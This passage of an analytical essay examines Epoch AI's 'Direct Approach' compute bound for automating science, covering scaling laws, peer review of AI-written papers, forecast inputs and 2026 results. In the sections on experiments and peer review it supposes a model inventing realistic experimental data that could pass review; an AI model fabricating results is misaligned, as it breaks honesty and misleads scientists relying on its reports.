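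The judge's test could also miss a lack of originality because major discoveries are rare. Suppose one paper in a thousand contains a major discovery, and a model imitates all the others perfectly but never makes one. An ideal judge would have to read about 2,300 of the model's papers to reach odds of 10 to 1 that a machine wrote them, so a test that ends after one paper has almost no chance of revealing the difference. Such a model could still transform science by cheaply producing many ordinary results, but a forecaster should not assume that it would also produce the rare papers that open new fields.

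### Experiments and the physical world

Most sciences also depend on observation. One reader argued that scientists spend so much on equipment because they can't find out whether an idea is true by reading alone. Barnett agreed, and explained that the method tries to predict when language models will reason as reliably as people over long texts. Such models might not have a large scientific or economic effect immediately. Barnett had assumed, without defending the assumption, that transformative AI would follow once they existed, and called this "questionable".

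This reply considerably narrows the claim. If the Direct Approach predicts only good reasoning, then forecasting automated science requires a separate estimate of how quickly laboratories could test a model's ideas. Barnett suggested combining the method with a broader model of how AI affects the economy, but had not yet done so.

The competence premise also has a gap when papers report experimental results. Suppose a chemist reports the melting point of a new compound. Nobody can know the exact value just from reading earlier papers, so this uncertainty is part of the irreducible loss in the scaling law. A model that invents melting points with realistic frequencies matches the human distribution perfectly and has no reducible loss on those numbers. A reader would have to make the compound and melt it to tell the model's paper from a real one.

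Barnett's argument referred to papers that are honest as well as good, which rules out invented data. But the text alone may not reveal whether the author got the numbers honestly. For experimental work, the premise therefore requires a judge with access to a laboratory. In mathematics and much of computer science, the judge can check a claim with the paper, its code and a computer.

### The work that papers leave out

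A paper records the results of a project and omits most of the work. Before writing it, a researcher may have abandoned several hypotheses, fixed faulty equipment and thrown away a month of data. One reader of Barnett's proposal doubted that it should use the length of the final paper. The equations that describe nature tend to be short, but finding them probably requires keeping many things in mind.

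Barnett argued that good papers require the earlier steps, and he also suggested treating the length as uncertain. The upper end of Epoch's interval is 222,000 tokens, about the length of 40 average papers. A project's complete notes, code and messages could be longer still. At 560,000 tokens, the length of 100 papers, the original law gives a ceiling of about 4 × 10^43 FLOP, thousands of times higher than the 10^40 that Barnett considered a reasonable hard upper bound.

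The Direct Approach's upper bound on compute is probably higher than research requires. Scientists make mistakes in their notes and correct them later, so a model does not need to pass for a human over the whole record to finish a project. Imitating finished papers is also an unusually hard way to learn, like being taught mathematics by seeing the first half of a proof and having to write the rest without pausing to think or correcting an error. A model that can write drafts, test ideas and start again may need much less compute to reach the same standard.

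How far imitation can go depends on how much of the work is recorded. Software development leaves an unusually full record. Version-control systems, which track changes to code, store each edit with its date and often the reason for it, alongside bug reports, reviewers' comments and automated tests. A model can learn from the order in which programmers made and fixed their mistakes, and a judge can test the finished program by running it.

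Chemistry papers leave out much of what chemists learn in the laboratory. A published method gives quantities and temperatures, but it may not mention the failed attempts or the slight change of colour at which the chemist stopped heating. A model could imitate every published chemistry paper perfectly and still lack this knowledge. Laboratories could record more of it with video and detailed electronic notebooks, but a forecaster would then need a scaling law for this new kind of data too.

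### AI-written papers in peer review

Liu treats peer review as a kind of Turing test, in which an AI counts as a scientist once its papers can pass. Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, tried something close to this in 2025. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that proposes hypotheses, runs machine-learning experiments and writes up the results. With the organisers' agreement, the team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

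One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, high enough for acceptance, and the team then withdrew it as planned. The other two scored too low. People had chosen the three from a larger number that the system produced. Workshops also accept a larger share of submissions than the main conference, and Sakana thought none of the three would have met the main conference's standard.

The reviewers knew that some submissions might come from an AI, but not which ones. They were judging quality rather than authorship, so their scores can't be used to estimate the slowdown. They might have suspected that a machine wrote the successful paper and still thought it good enough. One success in three is also compatible with an underlying acceptance rate anywhere from about 1 to 91 percent.

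The result fits the view that the Direct Approach gives an upper bound. With a slowdown of 53, the original law implies that a judge could recognise text from a model of GPT-4's size after about 900 tokens, which is much shorter than a full paper. Sakana's system still got a paper through review, because it could run experiments and revise its drafts, and because the reviewers did not require the system to pass for a human.

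To test the competence premise more directly, reviewers could read a mix of many AI and human papers and judge quality and authorship separately. Other researchers would then need to repeat a sample of the experiments, because reviewers could give a high rating to a well-written paper with invented data and believe a human wrote it.

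## Forecasts of automated science with and without the bound

The Direct Approach estimates an amount of compute rather than a date. To forecast when science will be automated, Epoch's interactive model also estimates how much compute developers will have in each future year.

### How the interactive model works

Epoch AI counts transformative AI as having arrived in the first year in which

A · I · F > T

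- I is the money spent on the largest training run, in dollars.
- F is the number of operations that a dollar buys.
- A is the gain from better algorithms.
- T is the compute requirement from the Direct Approach.

I × F is the physical compute of the run. Multiplying by A turns it into effective compute, the amount that the older algorithms would have needed for the same result. The model draws random values for all the inputs, checks when the left side exceeds T, and repeats this many times. The probability of arrival by 2030 is the share of simulations in which the left side exceeds T by that year.

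For 2023, Epoch put the cost of the largest training run at $61 million and the compute a dollar buys at 4 × 10^17 FLOP, which gives 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. In its forecast, spending then grows quickly until it nears a fixed share of world output, after which it can grow only as fast as the economy. The 80 percent range for that share, 0.0137 to 1.46 percent, corresponds to between $16 billion and $1.7 trillion in 2023. Algorithmic progress also slows as it approaches a limit.

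| Input | Epoch's value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling law | Constants for web text | Measurement, with the spread chosen by judgement |
| Length of text | 2,000 to 222,000 tokens | Staff poll, starting from measured paper lengths |
| Slowdown factor | Median 53 | Staff poll |
| Correction for the bound being an upper one | 5/7 | Judgement |
| Growth in spending | 146 to 246 percent a year | Historical trend |
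| Largest share of world output | 0.0137 to 1.46 percent | Judgement |
| Growth in chip speed | Projection for top GPUs | Historical trend |
| Extra gains from specialised chips | At most 250-fold | Staff poll, with the cap based on Google's AI chips |
| Algorithmic progress in computer vision | 0.4 orders of magnitude a year | Measurement |
| Adjustment from vision to transformative models | A multiplier | Staff poll |
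| Limit on algorithmic progress | A maximum gain over 2023 | Staff poll |

Most of the measured inputs describe how fast compute grows. The estimate of the requirement T relies on two polls and a scaling law for the wrong kind of text.

Even the measured inputs may contain errors. Epoch reports that spending on large training runs grew by between 26 and 151 percent a year from 2015 to 2022, but it assumes growth of 146 to 246 percent, nearly all of which is above the historical range. If Epoch meant each year's spending as a percentage of the previous year's, the assumed growth would be 46 to 146 percent, which fits the historical data much better.

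### Adjusting for the absence of transformative AI

Some combinations of inputs give a requirement so low that developers had already met it by 2023. Epoch reduces the weight of these with a Bayesian update. It assumes that if the requirement is T, a world whose largest training runs use C FLOP has transformative AI arriving at a rate of (C/T)^0.3 per year. It then takes into account eight years of runs at 10^17 FLOP, two years at 10^23 and one year at 10^25, none of which produced it. The probability of seeing nothing in all that time is

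exp(−[8 · (10^17/T)^0.3 + 2 · (10^23/T)^0.3 + (10^25/T)^0.3])

A requirement of 10^23 FLOP keeps only about 0.2 percent of its weight, so the update nearly eliminates it. The share kept is 22 percent for 10^25, 68 percent for 10^27 and 95 percent for 10^30. The assumed exponent of 0.3 controls how gradually this share rises.

Epoch also applies its 5/7 correction, which moves the requirements towards 10^25 FLOP. The original law's requirement for a 5,600-token paper falls from 3 × 10^30 to about 9 × 10^28 FLOP, and a requirement of 10^35 falls to about 10^32. Because Epoch chose 10^25 as the fixed point, the correction can never lower a requirement from above the largest training run of 2023 to below it.

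### The dates

With its latest default inputs, the model gives a 57 percent chance of transformative AI by 2030, 85 percent by 2050 and 91 percent by 2100. The median year is 2029, with a 10 percent chance by 2025 and a 90 percent chance by 2084. Epoch presents these as the predictions of a well-informed extrapolation and says they are not its authors' overall views.

The long tail comes from the limits on growth. Suppose spending doubles each year, hardware improves by 30 percent and algorithms improve by 0.4 orders of magnitude. Effective compute then grows about 6.5-fold a year and reaches roughly 2 × 10^30 FLOP in 2029. At that rate, another tenfold increase takes 15 months. But once spending has reached its limit and algorithms have stopped improving, growth can come only from hardware and the economy. Spending that grew only with the world economy, at 1.9 percent a year, would take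 122 years to increase tenfold. Developers in this model therefore tend to reach the requirement soon or wait a very long time. Epoch acknowledges that such extrapolations can overstate the chance of very long waits.

Fast growth also makes the date look more reliable than the requirement behind it. At these rates, an error of five orders of magnitude in T, about the difference between the ceilings for web text and code, would move the date by only six years, or just over four after the 5/7 correction.

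Epoch's median was 2036 in the version that forecasters examined in 2023, and Convergence Analysis later reported 2033. In October 2023, Epoch raised its range for annual spending growth, previously 34 to 91 percent, to the current one when it switched from the trend for the very largest training runs to the trend for all significant ones. Epoch also changed its estimate of algorithmic progress, introduced the 5/7 correction and fixed a bug that had produced extremely low requirements in a few simulations. None of these revisions used new measurements of how models learn scientific text.

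### What other forecasters' inputs do to the model

Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, put forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) into the 2023 version. In that tournament, 80 superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, and 89 experts spent four months discussing long-term risks in 2022. The tournament's questions covered spending and algorithmic progress but not the compute that transformative AI would need, so Hadshar kept Epoch's estimate of that requirement and changed the growth rates.

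| | Epoch's inputs | Superforecasters' inputs | Experts' inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in spending per year | 34 to 91% | 6 to 11% | 6 to 20% |
| Median arrival | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Probability by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |
| Probability by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| Forecasters' own probability by 2070 | | 3.75% | 16% |

Growth in spending made the biggest difference, followed by algorithmic progress. Epoch could use newer research here, since the tournament ended in October 2022. The superforecasters expected the most expensive training run to cost about $35 million, but Epoch estimated that GPT-4 had already cost more than that.

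The last two rows of the table are harder to reconcile. With the superforecasters' growth rates, the model gives a 53 percent chance by 2070, while the superforecasters gave less than 4 percent. Slow growth cannot explain the difference, because the model already assumes it. Hadshar thinks the forecasters would probably have rejected the model's assumptions. They may have thought the compute requirement was too low, or doubted that an AI able to do research would transform the economy.

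The superforecasters' answers were not entirely consistent. They gave a 3.75 percent chance of transformative AI by 2070, which the survey defined as world output rising more than 15 percent above its previous peak in a single year. In the same survey, they gave only a 3 percent chance of growth that large by 2100, although it cannot be less likely by 2100 than by 2070.

### A ceiling, a price and a requirement

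Barnett, Liu and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel all used figures close to 10^35 FLOP, and drew very different messages from them.

Barnett's essay for Epoch AI presented 10^35 FLOP as good news for the feasibility of transformative AI. The figure includes an allowance for harder data and is about a million times lower than the 10^41 FLOP of the evolution anchor in Cotra's report. Barnett's own estimate of the requirement centred on 10^32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms, give or take three orders of magnitude. Barnett expected transformative AI within about 15 years if nothing delayed it, but gave a median of 2045 after allowing for regulation, other delays and errors in the model.

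Liu estimated the cost of almost the same amount of compute. With a judge whose slowdown is 10, GPT-4 should pass for a human over about 150 words. A 4,000-word paper is 27 times as long, which requires about 2 × 10^9 times the compute under the original Chinchilla law. GPT-4 used an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the paper-writing model would need 4 × 10^34. Liu assumed that GPT-4 cost $10 million and scaled that by the same factor to get $2 × 10^16, or 200 years of world output. Even if the world devoted half its output to the project and grew by 2 percent a year, the project would take until 2133.

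This calculation holds algorithms and prices at their GPT-4 levels, while Epoch's model assumes that both improve. At the round growth rates used above, effective compute would pass 4 × 10^34 FLOP in about 2034, in a training run costing around $150 billion. That cost is within Epoch's range for the most that anyone would spend. Liu's price is best read as an argument against enlarging GPT-4 without improving its data or architecture.

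Patel's essay *Will scaling work* is a debate between two invented characters, Believer and Skeptic. Skeptic argues that developers are about to run out of good text and that, by rough scaling curves, an AI that can write a scientific paper will need 10^35 FLOP. Skeptic treats this figure as an obstacle developers have to overcome, rather than as an amount that should be enough.

On 29 December 2023, a reader of Patel (2023) objected that this was "almost the opposite of the truth", pointing out that Barnett and Besiroglu present the figure as an upper bound. Nothing in the method makes 10^35 a minimum for doing science, though one could defend it as a central estimate for imitation, since the scaling law for papers might be worse than the one for web text.

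Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that communication and processing delays would cap a single training run on modern GPU systems at between 3 × 10^30 and 10^32 FLOP. Developers would need a new kind of computer network if science required 10^35 physical operations, but the cap does not rule out automated science if 10^35 is only an upper bound. The 10^35 figure also assumes 2022 algorithms, and algorithms 100,000 times as efficient would reduce it to 10^30, below the cap.

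### The ceiling and the record of 2026

By late 2026, AI systems had done enough original mathematics to be compared with these ceilings. In November, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Thezvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

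Nobody has published the training compute of the model that found this proof. Kaplan wrote in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that this figure includes reinforcement learning. A reply there points out that the strongest released models, Mythos and Fable, could be exceptions. *Model size scaling in 2023 2031* gives an outside estimate of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, probably for Mythos 5, but Anthropic says that outsiders usually guess too high.

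The model behind the proof may be unreleased. Kaplan's charts include three internal models from August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Kaplan's statement about compute doesn't cover them, so a comparison should allow for a range of training compute.

It also has to convert physical compute into effective compute, because the ceilings assume 2022 algorithms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Its method combines many tests and also underlies the ability index that Epoch and Anthropic use. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the method estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability together, so that models can be compared even if they took different tests.

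Sixfold gains each year multiply compute by about 1,300 over four years. The table also shows the result with the slower rate that Epoch's model took from computer vision, about 2.5-fold a year before the polled adjustment.

| Physical training compute (FLOP) | Effective compute at 2.5-fold a year | Effective compute at sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 4 × 10^27 | 1.3 × 10^29 |
| 1.3 × 10^27 | 5 × 10^28 | 1.7 × 10^30 |

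All four figures are below Barnett's ceiling of 10^35, by nearly five orders of magnitude at the least and more than seven at the most. Even a model with ten times the compute of the outside estimate would fall almost four orders of magnitude short at the faster rate.

Because 10^35 FLOP is an upper bound, a success with far less compute does not refute it. But if the model behind the proof used an amount within this range, the bound was very loose for this kind of mathematics. Epoch had expected a gap of no more than a few orders of magnitude between the bound and the actual requirement, and its 5/7 correction lowers the bound by only about three orders of magnitude.

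The ceilings for a 5,600-token paper are much closer to the figures in the table. The original Chinchilla law gives 3 × 10^30 FLOP, less than twice the largest figure. The refitted law gives 4 × 10^28, and three of the four figures exceed it. If that ceiling and the conversion are both right, a base model from 2026 trained on suitable text should already be able to write a paper that Epoch's typical judge cannot tell from a human's. Researchers could test this. Success with less compute than the ceiling would be consistent with it, but a failure in this test would be evidence that either the ceiling or the conversion is wrong.

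The conversion is doubtful here because Ho and colleagues measured efficiency by test scores, whereas the Direct Approach requires a measure of efficiency at predicting text. Reinforcement learning can raise test scores without lowering the loss, so the sixfold rate may overstate the gain in imitation.

The proof's length illustrates another reason the bound was loose. At ten tokens a line, the shortened version has about 760,000 tokens. By the original law, passing for a human author over a text that long would take around 10^44 FLOP. Claude did not have to meet this standard, because Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow and the model can try again. Claude also worked with Alpöge, so the proof doesn't show what a model can do alone.

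Epoch's model would also count an AI as transformative in the same year it reached the requirement. By December 2026, nothing comparable to the industrial revolution had followed the proofs. The proofs may be too recent to have had much effect, or mathematics may be too small a part of research for them to have one.

### What a bound on training leaves out

The Direct Approach counts the compute used to train a model but not the compute used to run it. This omission is harmless for writing a finished paper. Under the original law, the model that can pass for a human over 5,600 tokens has 3.8 × 10^13 parameters. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the whole paper takes about 4 × 10^17 FLOP, which costs roughly a dollar at Epoch's 2023 prices.

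Research can take far more compute, because an AI system may explore thousands of approaches to a problem, run programs to test them and discard nearly everything it writes. A developer can use less compute for training and more for these attempts, so a training run well below the bound may be enough for a discovery that takes much more compute in total. A fair comparison between the 2026 proofs and the bound would require both the training compute and the compute used for the attempts, but the published figures cover at most the training compute.

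The compute needed to run an AI scientist also affects how soon it could change the economy. In the essay for Epoch AI, Barnett estimated that all the AI hardware in the world in 2023 could perform at most 10^22 operations per second. If an AI needed 10^15 operations per second to match a human brain, that hardware could run about 10 million AI workers, compared with a human labour force of around 3 billion. Largely for this reason, Barnett put the chance of transformative AI within four years of May 2023 at only about 1 percent. The interactive model doesn't include this hardware limit, and its estimate was a 10 percent chance by 2025.

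The evidence from mathematics does not carry over easily to laboratory science. A computer can check a long proof without a person reading it, so a model can learn from millions of attempts and discard the failures. When a model proposes a new battery material, someone has to make and measure it before the model can learn from the result. The bound may be just as loose for chemistry, but the proofs provide little evidence either way.

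### Forecasts that start from compute alone

The record also raises a problem for Epoch's growth assumptions. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that much of the recent gain in ability came from better algorithms. He added that training compute tracks the frontier less accurately than people had expected, and that progress may speed up as AI takes over more of the algorithmic research, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*.

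Epoch's model includes algorithmic progress, with an 80 percent range of 0.24 to 0.78 orders of magnitude a year for the underlying rate. The sixfold annual gain equals 0.78 orders of magnitude, the top of that range. The polled multiplier, whose median is about two thirds in the published specification, reduces the rate further. The model also extrapolates past trends and does not include any acceleration from AI. Barnett discussed how much this might matter using Tom Davidson's economic model, in which partly automated research speeds up later research. That model reaches full automation in about 2040 with this effect and in 2053 without it.

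METR looked for such an acceleration inside Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report METR's estimate that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause, and its best guess was that much of the speed-up came from AI itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can check little of this.

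If algorithms improve at an unpredictable rate, even a perfect scaling law for scientific papers would give an uncertain date for automated science. A forecaster can instead track what AI systems do and extrapolate from that.

### Extrapolating test scores

Barnett would have liked to use such results in 2023, but wrote in an essay for Epoch AI that nobody had data on how AI was improving at most tasks in the economy. The essay offers the Direct Approach as a theoretical substitute. Barnett was optimistic that such data would show regular trends. A 2023 study by Owen had found that average scores on broad collections of tests rise smoothly with scale, even though some individual abilities appear suddenly.

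Later work examined individual tests. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, looked again at 46 tasks from an earlier study to see whether a model's loss predicts its score. In the best case the two follow a simple formula:

y = a · e^(cx) + b

Here y is the score, x is the loss on a chosen set of text, and a, b and c are fitted constants. Lourie and colleagues judged that only 18 tasks, or 39 percent, closely followed such a curve. Of the others, nine showed no trend, seven were too noisy, six rose and fell, four got worse as models improved, and two jumped suddenly. The tasks closest to science did not follow the curve closely. PubMedQA, which asks about biomedical research, jumped suddenly, and the mathematics test MathQA showed no trend.

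The choice of text for measuring the loss also mattered. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, one training collection looked better than another when the researchers measured loss on web pages, but worse when they measured it on computer code. Changing the experimental set-up could also alter the results. In one study, scores on a test of common sense rose and fell as loss improved, while in another they followed a clean curve.

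In *Can Humans Reliably Detect Scaling Laws*, Robertson (2025) objected that the figure of 18 depends on judging graphs by eye, since Lourie and colleagues gave no numerical rule for a close fit. Robertson had OpenAI's o3 model classify the same 46 graphs four times, using three prompts. With a very strict prompt, o3 classified 3 tasks as predictable. In the other three attempts, two of which used the same prompt, it classified 23, 24 and 30 as predictable.

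These raters were all the same AI model, so the experiment doesn't measure how much human experts would disagree, but it shows that the published definition allows very different counts. Still, 16 tasks failed under every rule, including all nine without a trend and all four that got worse. Irregular scaling is therefore common, even if the 39 percent figure is unreliable. Robertson accepted the examples in which a change of text or set-up altered the trend.

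Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, were more successful when they left out the loss altogether. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and predicted scores on 12 tests directly from training compute:

−ln Q = A/C^α

Q is the share of questions a model gets right, adjusted for guessing on multiple-choice tests, and C is training compute. A and α are constants for each test. For example, if each tenfold increase in compute halves the left side, a model that scores 50 percent will score 71 percent after one such increase and 84 percent after two.

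They fitted the formula to runs between 3 × 10^18 and 6 × 10^21 FLOP, then predicted the performance of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The predictions were off by 2 percentage points on average, and by 5.6 on a set of school mathematics problems. A second formula describes how the pass rate on programming tests rises when a model makes several attempts, so it covers some of the inference compute that the Direct Approach omits.

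This method avoids the hardest measurement in the Direct Approach, estimating the entropy of scientific text to within a few hundredths of a nat, because its main formula assumes that a perfect score is possible. An alternative version allows for tests that contain wrong answers. But a 6.7-fold extrapolation is tiny compared with the seven to nine orders of magnitude that the Direct Approach covers. Krajewski and colleagues also excluded runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, because the results were too noisy. A forecaster therefore cannot extrapolate from scores on a research task that every available model fails.

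### Measuring tasks by how long people take

METR uses a scale that can include harder tasks as models improve. Its time horizon is the length of task that a model completes about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, and stronger models have appeared since. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that growth in Epoch's ability index accelerated by 90 percent in April 2024, and growth in the time horizon accelerated by 40 percent in October 2024. Both changes roughly coincide with the rise of reasoning models and the greater use of reinforcement learning.

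The time horizon resembles the length of text in the Direct Approach, since both treat research as a task that a model must sustain for long enough. The calculation is much simpler, however, because it requires no scaling law, judge or estimate of training compute. Suppose a research project takes a person 1,000 hours, about half a working year. Starting from 12 hours, the horizon has to double 6.4 times to reach that length. If it doubles every four months, it will get there in the spring of 2028, and if it doubles every seven months, in late 2029.

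Forecasts based on time horizons need the tasks to represent research. Chan and Huamani report METR's caution that the acceleration at Anthropic might be limited to "well-specified tasks", which a program or a language model can grade. A scientist often has to decide which question to ask and when to abandon an experiment, and no program can grade those decisions. A model could reach a horizon of 1,000 hours on gradable tasks and still make them poorly. Succeeding half the time is plenty for proofs that a computer can check, but it may be too little for a project in which one undetected mistake spoils everything that follows.

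*General capability* (Lewis 2026) argues that, unlike temperature in degrees Celsius, no measure of AI ability has units of constant size. A graph of scores can therefore bend or straighten because of the test rather than the models. Cotra raised much the same objection in 2020, and it applies again to forecasts that return to task results. It matters less for predicting when models will complete a particular kind of project, because that question has an answer whatever the shape of the curve.

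Using task results therefore mostly replaces one missing-data problem with another. The Direct Approach lacks a scaling law for complete scientific papers, and the alternatives lack a representative set of research projects with human completion times and trustworthy grades. Such a set would be easier to build in some fields than in others. Machine learning researchers can give a model a real project, let it run the experiments on a computer and compare its results with a colleague's. In chemistry or medicine, each attempt may occupy a laboratory for months, and fitting a trend would require many attempts by several generations of models.
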